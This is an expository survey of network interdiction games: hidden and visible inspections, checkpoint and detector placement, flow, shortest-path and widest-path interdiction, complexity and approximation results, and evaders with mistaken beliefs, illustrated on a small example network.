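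Inspections at a single border are also easy to plan when they are hidden. Nehme imagines identical black boxes at every crossing, only some of which contain a detector. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to distribute 20 detectors among 100 crossings, but each smuggler passes only one crossing, so only the probability of a detector at each crossing matters. Adapting an idea of Washburn and Wood, Nehme therefore uses a linear program whose variables are these 100 probabilities and one number for each possible smuggler. He proves that a schedule with the chosen probabilities exists whenever each is at most 1 and they add up to the number of detectors. This relies on all detectors costing the same. Otherwise, even finding the interdictor's best reply to a smuggler's known plan is a knapsack problem.

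For the border with crossings A, B and C, dividing one sensor into fractions gave an evasion probability of 0.36, which is too low if the evader can see the sensor. If the sensor is hidden, 0.36 is correct, and each fraction is the probability of placing the whole sensor at that crossing.

### Checkpoints in a city with several targets

An attacker who enters a city may prefer some targets to others, but an artificial sink treats all destinations alike. Tsai and colleagues instead give each road an inspection probability and each junction a label. A junction's label can exceed the previous junction's by at most the inspection probability of the road between them, much as distances grow along a route in the shortest-path game. At a target, the label estimates the chance of catching an attacker who took the least-inspected route. A linear program chooses the inspection probabilities to minimise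 the most damage the attacker can expect to do, where expected damage is the target's value times the chance of getting through.

This is exact for one checkpoint, but it can overstate what several checkpoints achieve. In the paper's example, the interdictor has two checkpoints. Three parallel roads lead from the entrance to a target worth 1, and a single road leads from that target to a second one worth 2. In the linear program's solution, each parallel road is inspected with probability 0.6 and the last road with probability 0.2. Adding these gives a detection probability of 0.8 on the way to the second target, and therefore an expected loss of 0.4 at either target. The best real schedule has an expected loss of 0.444, because on some days both checkpoints are on the attacker's route and the second adds nothing once the first has stopped the attacker.

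The fixed number of checkpoints per day causes this error. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (Matuschke, 2022) studies random inspection plans that may inspect more arcs on some days than on others. The inspection probabilities along each route must add up to at least the route's required detection probability. Matuschke proves that this condition is also sufficient in any directed network, provided each route's required probability equals 1 minus the sum of fixed allowances for its arcs. A standard shortest-path algorithm then yields a suitable plan. Tsai and colleagues' example fits these conditions if one adds an artificial exit arc from each target. The interdictor can inspect all three parallel roads on 60% of days, only the last road on 20%, and nothing on the remaining 20%. This plan uses two checkpoints a day on average and limits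 the expected loss to 0.4. Whether the linear program is too optimistic therefore depends on whether the police can shift staff from one day to another.

With a fixed number of checkpoints, the linear program is still a useful starting point. Tsai and colleagues found that it matched the exact solution in 84% of 1,000 small random networks. They also proved a guarantee for choosing each checkpoint's road independently, in proportion to the program's probabilities. This method preserves at least 75% of the best achievable expected remaining value with two checkpoints, and at least 63% with any number.

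Their main test used a simplified map of the Seoul subway, with 46 stations and 62 links, where a checkpoint meant police on the trains between two stations. A general game solver took 275 seconds on the smallest case, which had one entrance, one target and two checkpoints, and failed to finish any larger case within 20 minutes. On the smallest case, the minimum-cut method took about 0.02 seconds and the linear program took 0.3. With five entrances and 15 targets worth 75 in total, the expected loss under the linear program was 7.3 for three checkpoints, 1.5 for ten and zero for 15. The test measures speed more than security, because the model assumes police on every train on a protected link. A follow-up paper, *Urban Security* (2010), also randomises police resources over a road network and includes a test on part of Mumbai's roads.

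Exact algorithms for several checkpoints and unequal targets often use the double-oracle method, which starts with a few actions for each side. It solves this small game, adds each side's best reply to the other's current plan, and repeats until neither reply improves on the plan. The loop in the shortest-path game is similar, but it adds only the evader's paths. Finding a best reply in these city games is NP-hard, however, and Zhuang and colleagues report that learned approximations introduce errors that add up over the rounds.

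Their own method trains a neural network to choose the attacker's route one junction at a time. A route's probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so the program never has to list the routes. In games with up to about 20,000 routes, the method got about as close to equilibrium as a similar method that lists every action, and it was faster on the medium-sized networks. On the network of 10,000 nodes, where the listing method failed, it outperformed a double-oracle method with learned replies. Several of the smaller tests had one checkpoint, perfect detection and targets of equal value. Without the limit on route length, a minimum-cut calculation would have solved those games exactly.

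### Monitoring a network with many detectors

In some inspection problems, the attacker sabotages parts of the network instead of travelling through it. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) considers a gas company whose staff can move portable detectors around its pipelines. A detector placed at a given site monitors a known set of components. The attacker damages several components at once, and the company wants to detect as large a share of the attacks as possible.

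With b detectors, this share lies between b/n and b/m, where n is the smallest number of sites that together monitor every component and m is the largest number of components such that no site monitors two of them. The company can place its detectors at b of the n sites, chosen at random, and so monitor each component with probability at least b/n. If the attacker picks targets at random from the m components, the company detects a share of at most b/m, because each detector monitors at most one of them.

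These plans are optimal when n and m are equal. This is true of the hidden-inspection game with perfect detection, where arcs are the sites and paths are the components. There, n is the size of the smallest cut and m is the largest number of paths that share no arc, so they are equal by the max-flow min-cut theorem. In a general monitoring problem, n and m can differ. Suppose there are three pipes and three sites, and each site monitors a different pair of pipes. Then n is 2 and m is 1, so with one detector the bounds are 1/2 and 1. The value is 2/3, which both sides can guarantee by choosing uniformly at random.

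A company that wants to detect a given share of attacks can also use n to decide how many detectors to buy. If n is 40 and the target is 75%, 30 detectors are enough. Computing n and m is NP-hard, but Dahan and colleagues found that modern solvers could compute both for large benchmark distribution networks. They also proved that, as long as the attacker can hit fewer than m components, neither the detection rate nor the company's best inspection plan depends on the number of attacks.

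## Why the objectives lead to different plans

On the same network and with the same budget, the best arc to attack depends on the evader's goal. The table below shows how destroying each arc in the example affects travel time, total flow and the capacity of the widest path. The widest path is the one whose smallest arc capacity is largest, and its capacity matters to an evader who has to send everything along one route. The last column gives the hidden inspector's best plan for comparison.

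| Arc destroyed | Shortest trip (hours) | Total flow | Widest path | How often a hidden inspector visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 9 | 5 | – |
| s-a | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| s-b | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| a-b | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| a-t | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| b-t | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Destroying b-t delays a lone traveller most but still lets 5 truckloads a day through. Destroying s-a cuts deliveries to 3 truckloads a day but leaves a 5-hour route. Under the best plan, the hidden inspector visits neither arc and catches one evader in five. Splitting the time equally between s-a and b-t would catch one in eight. If the interdictor destroyed one arc at random, using the odds from the inspector's best plan, the evader would need 3.4 hours on average and could send 5.6 truckloads a day.

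Travel time depends only on the best path that remains. The evader's two fastest paths both end with b-t, so losing that arc leaves only the slowest path, whatever its capacity. Total flow depends on all the paths together. Losing s-a closes two of the three paths and leaves only the one through the low-capacity arc s-b. Hidden detection depends on how the evader can randomize among the paths. An inspection on s-a or b-t misses three evaders in four, so the evader can send most of its trips over those arcs at little risk.

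The plans also differ because each objective uses different numbers, but the objectives would lead to different plans even if every arc had length 1, capacity 1 and detection probability 1. Destroying one arc would then never delay the evader, because s-a-t or s-b-t would always survive, and both take two hours. Destroying any arc except a-b would halve the flow. An inspector would catch half of the evaders if hidden and none if visible.

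### When the evader wants the widest path

In *The continuous maximum capacity path interdiction problem*, Tayyebi, Mitra and Sefair (2022) study an interdictor who can reduce each arc's capacity by any amount, at a fixed cost per unit. The evader sees the reduced capacities and takes the path with the largest remaining capacity. For example, the interdictor might be jamming a communications network that sends each message along a single route, where the weakest link limits the bandwidth.

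Tayyebi and colleagues know of no compact linear program for finding the widest path, so they can't merge the two players' problems by duality, but they can still solve the interdictor's problem in polynomial time. To leave no path wider than z, the interdictor must choose a cut and reduce every arc in it to a capacity of at most z. An arc of capacity u needs a reduction of u − z if u is greater than z, and none otherwise. Finding the cut with the lowest total cost is an ordinary minimum cut problem, with the cost of each arc's reduction in place of its capacity. The interdictor's best plan uses the smallest z that the budget allows. Tayyebi and colleagues narrow down the interval that contains this z, then find it with a discrete version of Newton's method.

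Suppose the interdictor can remove a total of 3 units of capacity in the example. The best plan for limiting the widest path reduces a-t from 5 to 2.5 and s-b from 3 to 2.5. Since a-b can carry only 2, no path then has a capacity above 2.5, and total flow falls to 6.5. Removing 3 units could instead reduce total flow to 6, but every plan that does so leaves a path with a capacity of 3 or more.

The yes-or-no version is also easy to solve. For each arc capacity z, the interdictor keeps only the arcs with capacity greater than z, then finds the set of arcs that takes the fewest resources to remove and cuts every remaining route from the evader's start to its destination.

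### Maximising or minimising a concave function

When the interdictor can divide its effort, the evader's shortest path length and the greatest flow are both concave functions of the interdictor's plan, but the interdictor wants to maximize the path length and minimize the flow. A function is concave if its value at a weighted average of two plans is never less than the same weighted average of its values at those plans. The smallest of several linear functions is always concave. The shortest path length is the smallest of the path lengths, each of which rises linearly with the effort spent on its arcs. The greatest flow is the smallest of the cut capacities, as in Royset and Wood's formulation, and each of these falls linearly with effort.

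Maximising a concave function is fairly easy, because a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Spreading the delay over several arcs is often better than putting it all on one. With 5 hours of delay to place, the shortest trip takes 5 hours if all the delay goes on s-a, 6 hours if it all goes on b-t, and 8 hours if 2 hours go on s-a and 3 on b-t.

A concave function can have many separate low points, which makes it harder to minimise. Suppose one unit of effort destroys any arc, and a fraction of a unit removes that fraction of the arc's capacity. Using one unit on a-t leaves a flow of 4. Moving a little of that effort to any other arc raises the flow, so a method that improves plans in small steps would stop there. The best target is s-a, which leaves a flow of 3, but shifting effort from a-t to s-a first raises the flow to about 6.3.

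A concave function takes its lowest value over the set of plans the budget allows at a corner of that set. When every arc takes one unit to destroy and the budget is a whole number, the corners are the plans that destroy some arcs completely and leave the others alone. Being able to destroy arcs partially then doesn't help the interdictor, and the problem is as hard as the version in which each arc must be either destroyed or left alone.

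Hidden inspection resembles the shortest-path game. The risk on a path is the sum, over its arcs, of the detection probability times the inspection probability, so inspecting an arc more often acts like lengthening it. The interdictor wants to make the shortest path as long as possible. With one inspector, the hidden game is the continuous shortest-path game on a network where every arc starts with length zero, the budget is 1, and each unit of length added to the arc from i to j requires 1/d_ij units of budget. Because the interdictor divides a probability among the arcs, it does not face the whole-number restriction that makes road destruction hard.

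This also explains why the inspector ignores b-t. With the real travel times, s-a-b-t is by far the quickest path, so the interdictor can start by delaying that path alone. With all lengths at zero, every path is equally attractive from the start, so the interdictor has to cover a whole cut at once. It chooses the cut where creating a given risk takes the least inspection time.

### How hard each problem is

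For the three games in which the evader sees the attack, the difficulty depends on whether the interdictor can divide its effort:

| What the evader wants | Effort can be divided | Each arc is destroyed or spared |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trip | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Greatest flow | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Widest path | polynomial | polynomial |

The entry for divided effort and flow has an easy exception. If every unit of capacity takes the same effort to remove, the interdictor should attack a minimum cut.

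Wood proved the hardness result for flow by showing that a fast method would also find cliques. A clique is a group of nodes in which every two are linked, such as a group of people who are all friends with each other. Deciding whether a network contains a clique of K nodes is a standard NP-hard problem. Tamta, Pande and Dhami (2014), in *Reduction of Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem from The Clique Problem*, restate Wood's construction, which in terms of friends goes as follows:

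1. Make a node for each friendship, and run an arc of capacity 2 to it from the source.
2. Make a node for each person, and run an arc of capacity 1 from it to the sink.
3. Run an arc of capacity 1 from each friendship to each of its two people.
4. Let the interdictor attack only the arcs that leave the source, at a cost of 1 each. Set the budget so that K(K − 1)/2 friendships survive, the number in a clique of K people.

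Each surviving friendship can send one unit to each of its two people, and each person can pass on one unit. The maximum flow therefore equals the number of people who still have a friendship. Any K(K − 1)/2 friendships involve at least K people, and exactly K only if those people form a clique. So the interdictor can reduce the flow to K exactly when the network contains a clique of K people.

With K = 3 and four friendships, the budget is 1. If three people are all friends and a fourth is friends with only one of them, destroying the arc to the fourth person's friendship leaves a flow of 3. If four people in a ring are friends only with their neighbours, the flow stays at 4 whichever arc the interdictor destroys. Tamta and colleagues also claim a polynomial-time method for finding cliques, but it fails on this ring. Their linear program returns 3, which would mean that the ring contains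 a clique of three, when it has none.

Drange, Fomin and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted Cuts*, prove that the flow problem is NP-complete on two-way networks even if every link costs the same to remove and has a capacity of one or two. They report no earlier proof for equal costs, although Royset and Wood credit one to Wood. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Zenklusen (2008), in *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs*, also credits Wood with the result, but counts costs as equal even when some arcs can't be removed.

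*An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* cites Khachiyan and colleagues (2008) for the result that the yes-or-no version of the travel-time problem, which includes finding the k most vital arcs, is computationally hard.

For a small fixed number of removals, k, the interdictor can still try every plan, but the exponent of the running time grows with k. Drange and colleagues prove that the flow problem is W[1]-hard, so a method whose exponent did not grow with k would yield a similar method for finding cliques of k nodes. That implication still holds, but the usual argument that no such method exists fails because it assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which has since been refuted.

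### Two hidden removals

Hiding the attack makes detection with one inspector solvable in polynomial time, but it can make flow interdiction harder. In *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, Matuschke (2025) considers an interdictor who removes k arcs at random, with probabilities that the evader knows. The evader must assign its flow to paths before learning which arcs are gone, and loses all the flow on any path that contains a removed arc.

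With one removal, the evader's loss is the flow on the removed arc. The evader therefore only has to decide how much flow to put on each arc, and a linear program of manageable size solves the game. With two removals, the loss also depends on how much flow passes through both removed arcs. In the example's flow of 9, arc s-a carries 6 units and b-t carries 4, but removing both loses 9 units instead of 10, because one unit takes the path s-a-b-t, which uses both arcs.

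Totals for each arc are no longer enough, so the evader has to plan path by path. Matuschke proves the problem is NP-hard for every fixed k above 1. The visible version can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k, because the interdictor can try every plan. This difference is unusual, because letting a player randomise normally makes a game easier to solve.

### Planar networks

Flow interdiction is easier if one can draw the network on a flat surface without any arcs crossing. Such a network has a dual, a second network with a node for each region of the drawing. Each arc of the original has a matching arc in the dual, which joins the regions on either side of it and has a length equal to the original arc's capacity. Zenklusen explains that a minimal cut in the original corresponds to a closed loop in the dual that separates the source from the sink.

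The example can be drawn with s on the left, t on the right, a at the top and b at the bottom. Since s and t both lie on the edge of the drawing, the area outside the network can be treated as two regions, one above and one below. Cuts correspond to walks from the upper region to the lower one. The walk that crosses s-a and then s-b has length 6 + 3 = 9, the capacity of the cut around s. The walk that crosses s-a, a-b and b-t has length 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Crossing a-b in this direction adds nothing to the length because the arc points into the source's group.

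Destroying an arc makes crossing it free. With one removal, the shortest walk crosses s-a for free and then s-b, for a length of 3. The interdictor now looks for the shortest walk with at most k free crossings, so an algorithm only has to count the free crossings along the way. The interdictor chooses both the walk and the free crossings, so this problem has no opponent, unlike the shortest-path game.

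If s and t do not lie on the same region, the loop has to go round one of them. Drange and colleagues handle this by fixing one path from s to t and looking for closed walks that cross it an odd number of times. For a network of n nodes, the running time grows roughly as k × n². They also correct Wood's remark that the planar problem had already been solved, because Wollmer's method starts by drawing an arc between s and t, which may be impossible without crossing other arcs.

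Real road networks are rarely quite planar because they have overpasses. Drange and colleagues extend the result to networks drawn on a surface with a fixed number of handles, which work like overpasses, provided the capacities aren't too large.

When arcs take different amounts of the budget to destroy, even a planar network with two nodes and several parallel arcs gives a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. This hardness is mild because the dual method takes time proportional to the size of the budget, so it works well for a few dozen air sorties. Networks with several sources or sinks are harder to handle because adding the usual artificial source can force arcs to cross. Zenklusen left open whether the planar problem with several sources and sinks is hard even when all the numbers are small.

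### How close fast methods can get

A planner who can't wait for the best plan might accept one that is provably close to it, but for flow on general networks the guarantees are weak. *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* (Chestnut and Zenklusen, 2015) gave the first method that stays within the budget and guarantees a limit on the flow left. On a network of n nodes, it leaves at most 2(n − 1) times as much flow as the best plan, or 198 times as much when there are 100 nodes.

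An earlier method by Burch and colleagues has a better guarantee but may exceed the budget. For a chosen number ε, it returns either a plan within the budget that leaves at most 1 + 1/ε times the optimal flow, or a plan that leaves no more than the optimal flow but exceeds the budget by a factor of up to 1 + ε. The planner can't choose which of the two it returns. With ε = 0.5, the plan may leave up to three times the optimal flow or go up to 50% over budget.

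Chestnut and Zenklusen also give a reason not to expect much improvement. The densest-k-subgraph problem is to choose k nodes with as many links among them as possible, so a clique is the best possible answer. They use a construction similar to Wood's to show that any method that solves flow interdiction within a factor α(n) of the optimum could be used to solve densest k-subgraph within a factor 2α(n²)². At the time, after years of work, the best method for densest k-subgraph had a factor of about the fourth root of n.

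The disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 made it less clear how hard flow interdiction is. *Hardness of Approximation of (Multi-)LCS over Small Alphabet* (2020) describes a result by Manurangsi that, if the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time method can distinguish a network with a clique of k nodes from one in which every group of k nodes has very few of the possible links. Chestnut and Zenklusen's construction extended this limit to flow interdiction, so the disproof removed the support for both limits.

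A weaker result rules out polynomial-time methods that get as close to the optimum as desired. One proof, by Feige, assumes that no fast method can prove that random logic formulas are unsatisfiable. The refutation does not settle whether that assumption is true.

The limit for travel time doesn't depend on such assumptions. *Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives* (2015) lists shortest-path interdiction as APX-hard, which means that, unless P equals NP, there is some constant factor above 1 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee. The same paper reports that, for flow on planar networks, the best plan can be approximated as closely as desired.

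### When attacks reinforce or duplicate each other

Two attacks reinforce each other (supermodularity) if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and duplicate each other (submodularity) if it is smaller. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* gives tests for both properties that use only the positions of the arcs.

For travel time, the test considers every loop in the network, ignoring the direction of the arcs when tracing it. If two arcs point in opposite directions around every loop they share, delaying both has at least as much effect as the sum of delaying each separately, whatever the arc lengths. If they point in the same direction around every such loop, delaying both has at most that much effect. For flow, the test replaces loops with routes that may begin or end at s or t but do not pass through either. Again, the effects reinforce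 each other if the arcs point in opposite directions and duplicate each other if they point in the same direction.

The arcs s-a and b-t share only one loop, s-a-t-b, and point opposite ways round it, so delays on them reinforce each other. A five-hour delay on s-a alone lengthens the shortest trip by 2 hours, and the same delay on b-t alone lengthens it by 3 hours, but both delays together lengthen it by 7 hours. For flow, the only route to check is s-a-b-t. The two arcs point the same way along it, so attacks on them duplicate each other. Destroying s-a removes 6 truckloads and destroying b-t removes 4, but destroying both removes only 9.

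These properties let a solver discard plans without evaluating them. When attacks duplicate each other, a plan can achieve no more than the sum of their separate effects. When they reinforce each other, the solver can list the arcs in some order and compute what each attack would add if all the earlier arcs on the list had already been hit. No plan can achieve more than the sum of these amounts over its targets. The number of linear programs needed to check the conditions grows with the square of the number of arcs open to attack.

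*Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* tests the new method against MibS, a general solver for problems with a leader and a follower. The interdictor had five attacks, the network's user could repair damage, and each run was limited to one hour. The first test used real road networks with 24 to 7,388 nodes and attacks that raised the demand or cut the supply at a node. The paper proves that such attacks never duplicate each other when the user can't make repairs. MibS ran out of time on the 1,603-node network of Terrassa, Spain, while the new method solved the largest network, Austin's, in under five minutes.

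The second test used maximum flow problems on random networks with 100 to 10,000 arcs. MibS reached the time limit at 5,000 arcs, and the new method solved the largest networks in under 250 seconds. Overall, the paper reports a speed-up of about an order of magnitude.

The flow test favoured the new method because its networks consisted entirely of links joined in series or in parallel, and all the arcs open to attack lay on a single cut, which guarantees that the conditions hold. On an ordinary network, two arcs may point the same way on one route and opposite ways on another. The solver can still get valid limits by applying the test to groups of arcs that meet the conditions, but the paper leaves open how best to choose the groups.

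## What each side knows about the other

The visible and hidden detection games differ only in what the evader knows, so comparing their results shows how much secrecy is worth. On the example network, the interdictor's best plans detect the evader with these probabilities:

| Inspectors | Visible | Hidden | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.038 |
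| 4 | 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |

With five inspectors, every arc has one and there is nothing left to hide. With two, the interdictor reaches 0.4 with the daily schedule from the hidden game:

| Arcs inspected | Probability | Path without an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| s-b, a-t | 0.6 | s-a-b-t |
| s-b, a-b | 0.2 | s-a-t |
| a-b, a-t | 0.2 | s-b-t |

Each of these pairs would be useless if the evader could see it, because it leaves one path free. But the evader doesn't know which path is free today, and on average every path carries a risk of 0.4. The best visible pairs are cuts, such as s-a with b-t, which leave no path free. An interdictor who learns how to hide its inspectors should therefore also change where it places them.

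Secrecy can also lengthen trips. Suppose the interdictor can delay one arc by 5 hours. If the evader sees the delay, the interdictor's best target is b-t, and the trip takes 6 hours. If the evader must choose a route without knowing where the delay is, the interdictor can pick s-a with probability 0.4 and b-t with probability 0.6. Every path then takes 8 hours on average.

In these hidden games, the evader knows the odds and responds to them. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) considers evaders who don't respond to the interdictor. This suits cases where the "evader" is a process on the network rather than a rational agent. If the evader in the example always takes the quickest path, one inspector on a-b catches every trip instead of one in five.

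### Shipments fixed in advance

In a zero-sum game, secrecy never hurts the interdictor, but it may not help. If the evader sees which arc the interdictor has removed before choosing a flow, the best target is s-a, which leaves 3 truckloads a day. If the evader has to commit to a flow without knowing which arc is gone, at least 3 truckloads can still arrive, because the evader's usual flow of 9 puts at most 6 on any arc.

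Secrecy matters more when the evader relies on being able to switch routes. In a network where 100 small roads, each with a capacity of one truckload a day, lead to a river with three bridges of unlimited capacity, suppose the interdictor can remove two links. If the evader sees the attack, destroying two bridges achieves nothing because the third can carry everything, so the interdictor's best attack is to destroy two roads, which leaves 98 truckloads. If the evader must divide the traffic among the bridges in advance, the interdictor can destroy two bridges at random, and only a third of the traffic, about 33 truckloads, gets through on average.

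Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, prove a limit on this advantage. With k removals, the best visible plan leaves at most k + 1 times the expected flow that the best hidden plan leaves. In the bridge example the ratio is 2.94, and it approaches 3 as the number of roads grows. The proof looks at an evader who limits the flow on every arc to some number θ:

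1. Let F be the greatest flow under this limit. Any k removals destroy at most kθ, so at least F − kθ arrives. Choose θ to make this guarantee as large as possible, taking the largest such θ if there is a tie. The hidden interdictor can't push the expected flow below the guarantee.
2. Raising θ further would not pay, so some minimum cut under the limit has fewer than k arcs with capacities above θ. A visible interdictor can destroy those arcs, which leaves at most F.
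3. If F is at least (k + 1)θ, the guarantee is at least F/(k + 1). The visible plan then leaves at most k + 1 times the guarantee.
4. Lowering θ would not pay either, so some minimum cut has at least k arcs whose flow is at the limit. If F is less than (k + 1)θ, it has exactly k. Destroying them leaves F − kθ, so the visible interdictor does as well as the hidden one.

In the example, θ is 6 and F is 9. With one removal, 9 is less than 2 × 6, so step 4 applies and secrecy has no value.

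Bertsimas and his co-authors also prove that an interdictor who randomises does exactly as well as one who sees the evader's flow before attacking. The evader gains nothing by randomising, because the average of several flows is also a permitted flow and does at least as well as choosing among them at random. The order of play therefore doesn't matter here either, and an interdictor who knows the flow doesn't need to randomise.

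When the interdictor can remove only one arc, the best lottery over arcs comes from solving the integer program for the visible flow game with its yes-or-no variables allowed to take fractional values. The fraction for each arc is the probability of removing it.

With several removals, the result also depends on what the evader can do after the attack. Bertsimas and colleagues compare an evader whose traffic must keep to fixed paths with one who reserves capacity on each arc in advance and can later redirect traffic within those reservations. Add a highway to the river with a capacity of 150 truckloads:

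| What the evader can do | Interdictor's best plan | Truckloads left |
|---|---|---|
| Plan everything after the attack | highway and one small road | 99 |
| Redirect within reservations | two random bridges | 83.3 |
| Keep to fixed paths | highway and one random bridge | 66.7 |

Redirection also makes the game easier to solve than Matuschke's fixed-path version, because a linear program can then solve it in polynomial time for any fixed number of removals. With fixed paths and two removals, simply limiting the flow on every arc still guarantees at least 3/4 of the best achievable flow.

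### Showing some detectors and hiding others

An interdictor may be able to hide only part of its equipment. At the border with crossings A, B and C, the evader gets through with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively without a sensor. Suppose the interdictor has two perfect sensors.

| Sensors | Best plan | Evasion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible | A and B | 0.4 |
| One visible, one hidden | visible at A; hidden at B (56%) or C (44%) | 0.22 |
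| Both hidden | A (80%), B (64%), C (55%) | 0.18 |

Hiding one sensor gives the interdictor about four fifths of the benefit of hiding both. The visible sensor closes the evader's favourite crossing, so the hidden one only has to cover the other two.

Nehme models this as a game in two stages. The interdictor first places the visible detectors, and the two sides then play the hidden game with the rest. The model suits decoys, and also secret upgrades to detectors that everyone can see. For a given smuggler and crossing j, let p_j be the evasion probability with no detector, q_j with only a hidden one, r_j with only a visible one, and s_j with both. Let t_j be 1 if crossing j has a visible detector and 0 otherwise, and let x_j be the probability that it has a hidden one. The smuggler's evasion probability θ must then satisfy, at every crossing,

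- θ ≥ p_j − (p_j − q_j)x_j − M_j t_j
- θ ≥ r_j − (r_j − s_j)x_j

where M_j is large enough to switch off the first constraint when there is a visible detector. The interdictor minimises the average θ over all possible smugglers, subject to a budget for each kind of detector.

If all hidden detectors cost the same, this is a mixed-integer program of manageable size, because only the visible detectors need yes-or-no variables. Setting M_j equal to p_j is always safe but can give loose bounds, as a long artificial delay does in the shortest-path game, so Nehme also derives a tighter formulation. However, Nehme proves that deciding which of an opponent's options to close publicly before a hidden game is NP-hard, even when each costs the same to close.

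### Publicity as deterrence

The evader in these games always travels, but a real smuggler may stay at home if the risk is too high. If a smuggler loses twice as much when caught as a successful trip earns, the trip is worthwhile only when the detection probability is below 1/3. In the example network, two visible inspectors detect the smuggler with probability 0.25, so the smuggler goes. Hiding the inspectors raises the probability to 0.4, which is enough to deter a smuggler who knows the odds. A smuggler who has never heard of the inspections still travels, and succeeds 60% of the time. The interdictor should therefore publish the odds and keep the locations secret.

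Nehme describes a model by Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier in which a defender protects several sites against terrorism and natural disasters. Because the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, the defender may do better by revealing its plan, provided the attacker has a single best response to it. In a similar model by Robert Powell, secrecy makes no difference when both sides place the same value on each target. The defender, which can divide its resources as finely as it likes, protects the most valuable target until the expected loss there equals that at the next most valuable target, then protects both, and so on until the resources run out.

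### An evader with mistaken beliefs

In Morton, Pan and Saeger's second model of nuclear smuggling, the two sides may also disagree about how risky each road is. The smuggler picks the path that looks safest by their own estimates, and the interdictor minimises the smuggler's real chance of getting through. A smuggler who knows about only some of the sensors is a special case, because they wrongly believe that some roads have none.

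Suppose the interdictor places visible sensors on s-b, a-b and a-t, and the evader thinks the one on a-b catches only one person in ten. The path s-a-b-t then looks safest to the evader, but the sensor on a-b actually catches everyone, so the detection probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

For travel time, *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* writes the problem with two sets of lengths. As before, interdicting an arc adds d_ij to its length, but now c_ij is its real length and ĉ_ij the length the evader believes it has. The interdictor solves

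max over x of Σ (c_ij + d_ij x_ij) y_ij,

where y is the path that minimises Σ (ĉ_ij + d_ij x_ij) y_ij. Bayrak and Bailey studied a similar game in 2008.

The players no longer compete over the same quantity, so an attack can help the evader. Suppose the evader in the example believes that a-t takes 1 hour, but it takes 5. Without an attack, the evader chooses s-a-t, expecting a 2-hour trip, but the trip takes 6 hours. If the interdictor destroys a-t, the evader switches to s-a-b-t and arrives in 3 hours. In the ordinary game, destroying a road can never shorten the trip, because the evader already takes the shortest path.

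The usual duality step also fails. The dual of the evader's problem gives the length the evader expects, 2 hours here, but the interdictor cares about the real length, 6 hours. The program must therefore track the evader's path and include constraints that make it the shortest by the evader's estimates. Ties also matter because two paths that look equally long to the evader may have different real lengths.

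Against any given interdiction plan, an evader with mistaken beliefs does no better than a well-informed one. An interdictor who knows about those mistakes can therefore do at least as well as against an evader with perfect information, and should avoid correcting the mistakes.

An evader might respond by training a machine-learning model to predict the arc costs from other data. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* compares two ways of training such a model. Prediction-focused training makes the predicted costs as accurate as possible, while decision-focused training minimizes the actual cost of the path chosen from those predictions, so errors that don't change the choice aren't penalized.

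Those errors can matter once the interdictor acts. Suppose one path takes 4 hours less than another, but the model has learned a difference of 2.5 hours. The model still picks the right path. If the interdictor then delays the quicker path by 3 hours, that path is still 1 hour quicker, but the model now picks the other. The paper addresses this by including interdicted networks in the training data, chosen at random or as the worst case for the evader.

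On simulated 5-by-5 grids with costs that were hard to predict, ordinary decision-focused training led to 26% more excess travel cost under interdiction than prediction-focused training. Adding random attacks to decision-focused training made the excess cost 6% lower than with prediction-focused training, and adding worst-case attacks made it 14% lower. Results were less consistent on the road network of Anaheim, California, with simulated costs. Under interdiction, prediction-focused training was best in the easier of two settings, but all the decision-focused methods beat it in the harder one, including ordinary decision-focused training, which included no attacks.

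### Attacks during the trip

Ketkov and Prokopyev describe a dynamic version of the sequential game in which the interdictor can attack each time the evader reaches a node, until the budget runs out. The evader sees each attack and can change course. The interdictor does at least as well as in the standard game, because it can still make all its attacks at the start.

Suppose the interdictor can destroy one arc in the example and waits. If the evader goes to b, the interdictor can destroy b-t and strand them there. From a, the evader can reach t directly or through b. If the interdictor destroys a-t, the evader goes through b and arrives after 3 hours in total. If the interdictor keeps waiting, the evader should take a-t and arrive after 6 hours. The 6-hour trip is as long as in the standard game, but the interdictor never has to attack.

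Without the arc a-b, the interdictor in the standard game could only force the evader onto the 6-hour route. In the dynamic game, it could stop the evader by waiting until the evader reached a or b and then destroying the only road onward. An evader who expects attacks along the way should therefore value junctions with several exits, even if they are not on the quickest route.

### Learning the network over many trips

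An interdictor may not know the network at first, but can learn it by watching the evader. Ketkov and Prokopyev summarise a model by Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré (2016) in which the two sides meet repeatedly. In each round, the interdictor blocks up to k arcs that it knows about, for that round only, and the evader takes the shortest remaining path. The interdictor then learns the existence and cost of every arc on that path.

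A greedy interdictor always blocks the k most vital arcs of the network it knows. If it knows only a range for an arc's cost, it assumes the value worst for the evader. Borrero and his co-authors prove that no policy is best on every network the interdictor might face, but that this greedy policy finds an optimal plan within a finite number of rounds and keeps to it. They also prove that for any policy not of this type, some greedy policy of this type does strictly better on at least one possible network.

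With one block per round and no initial knowledge, the example could go as follows:

| Round | Arc blocked | Evader's path | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | s-a-b-t | 3 |
| 2 | s-a | s-b-t | 5 |
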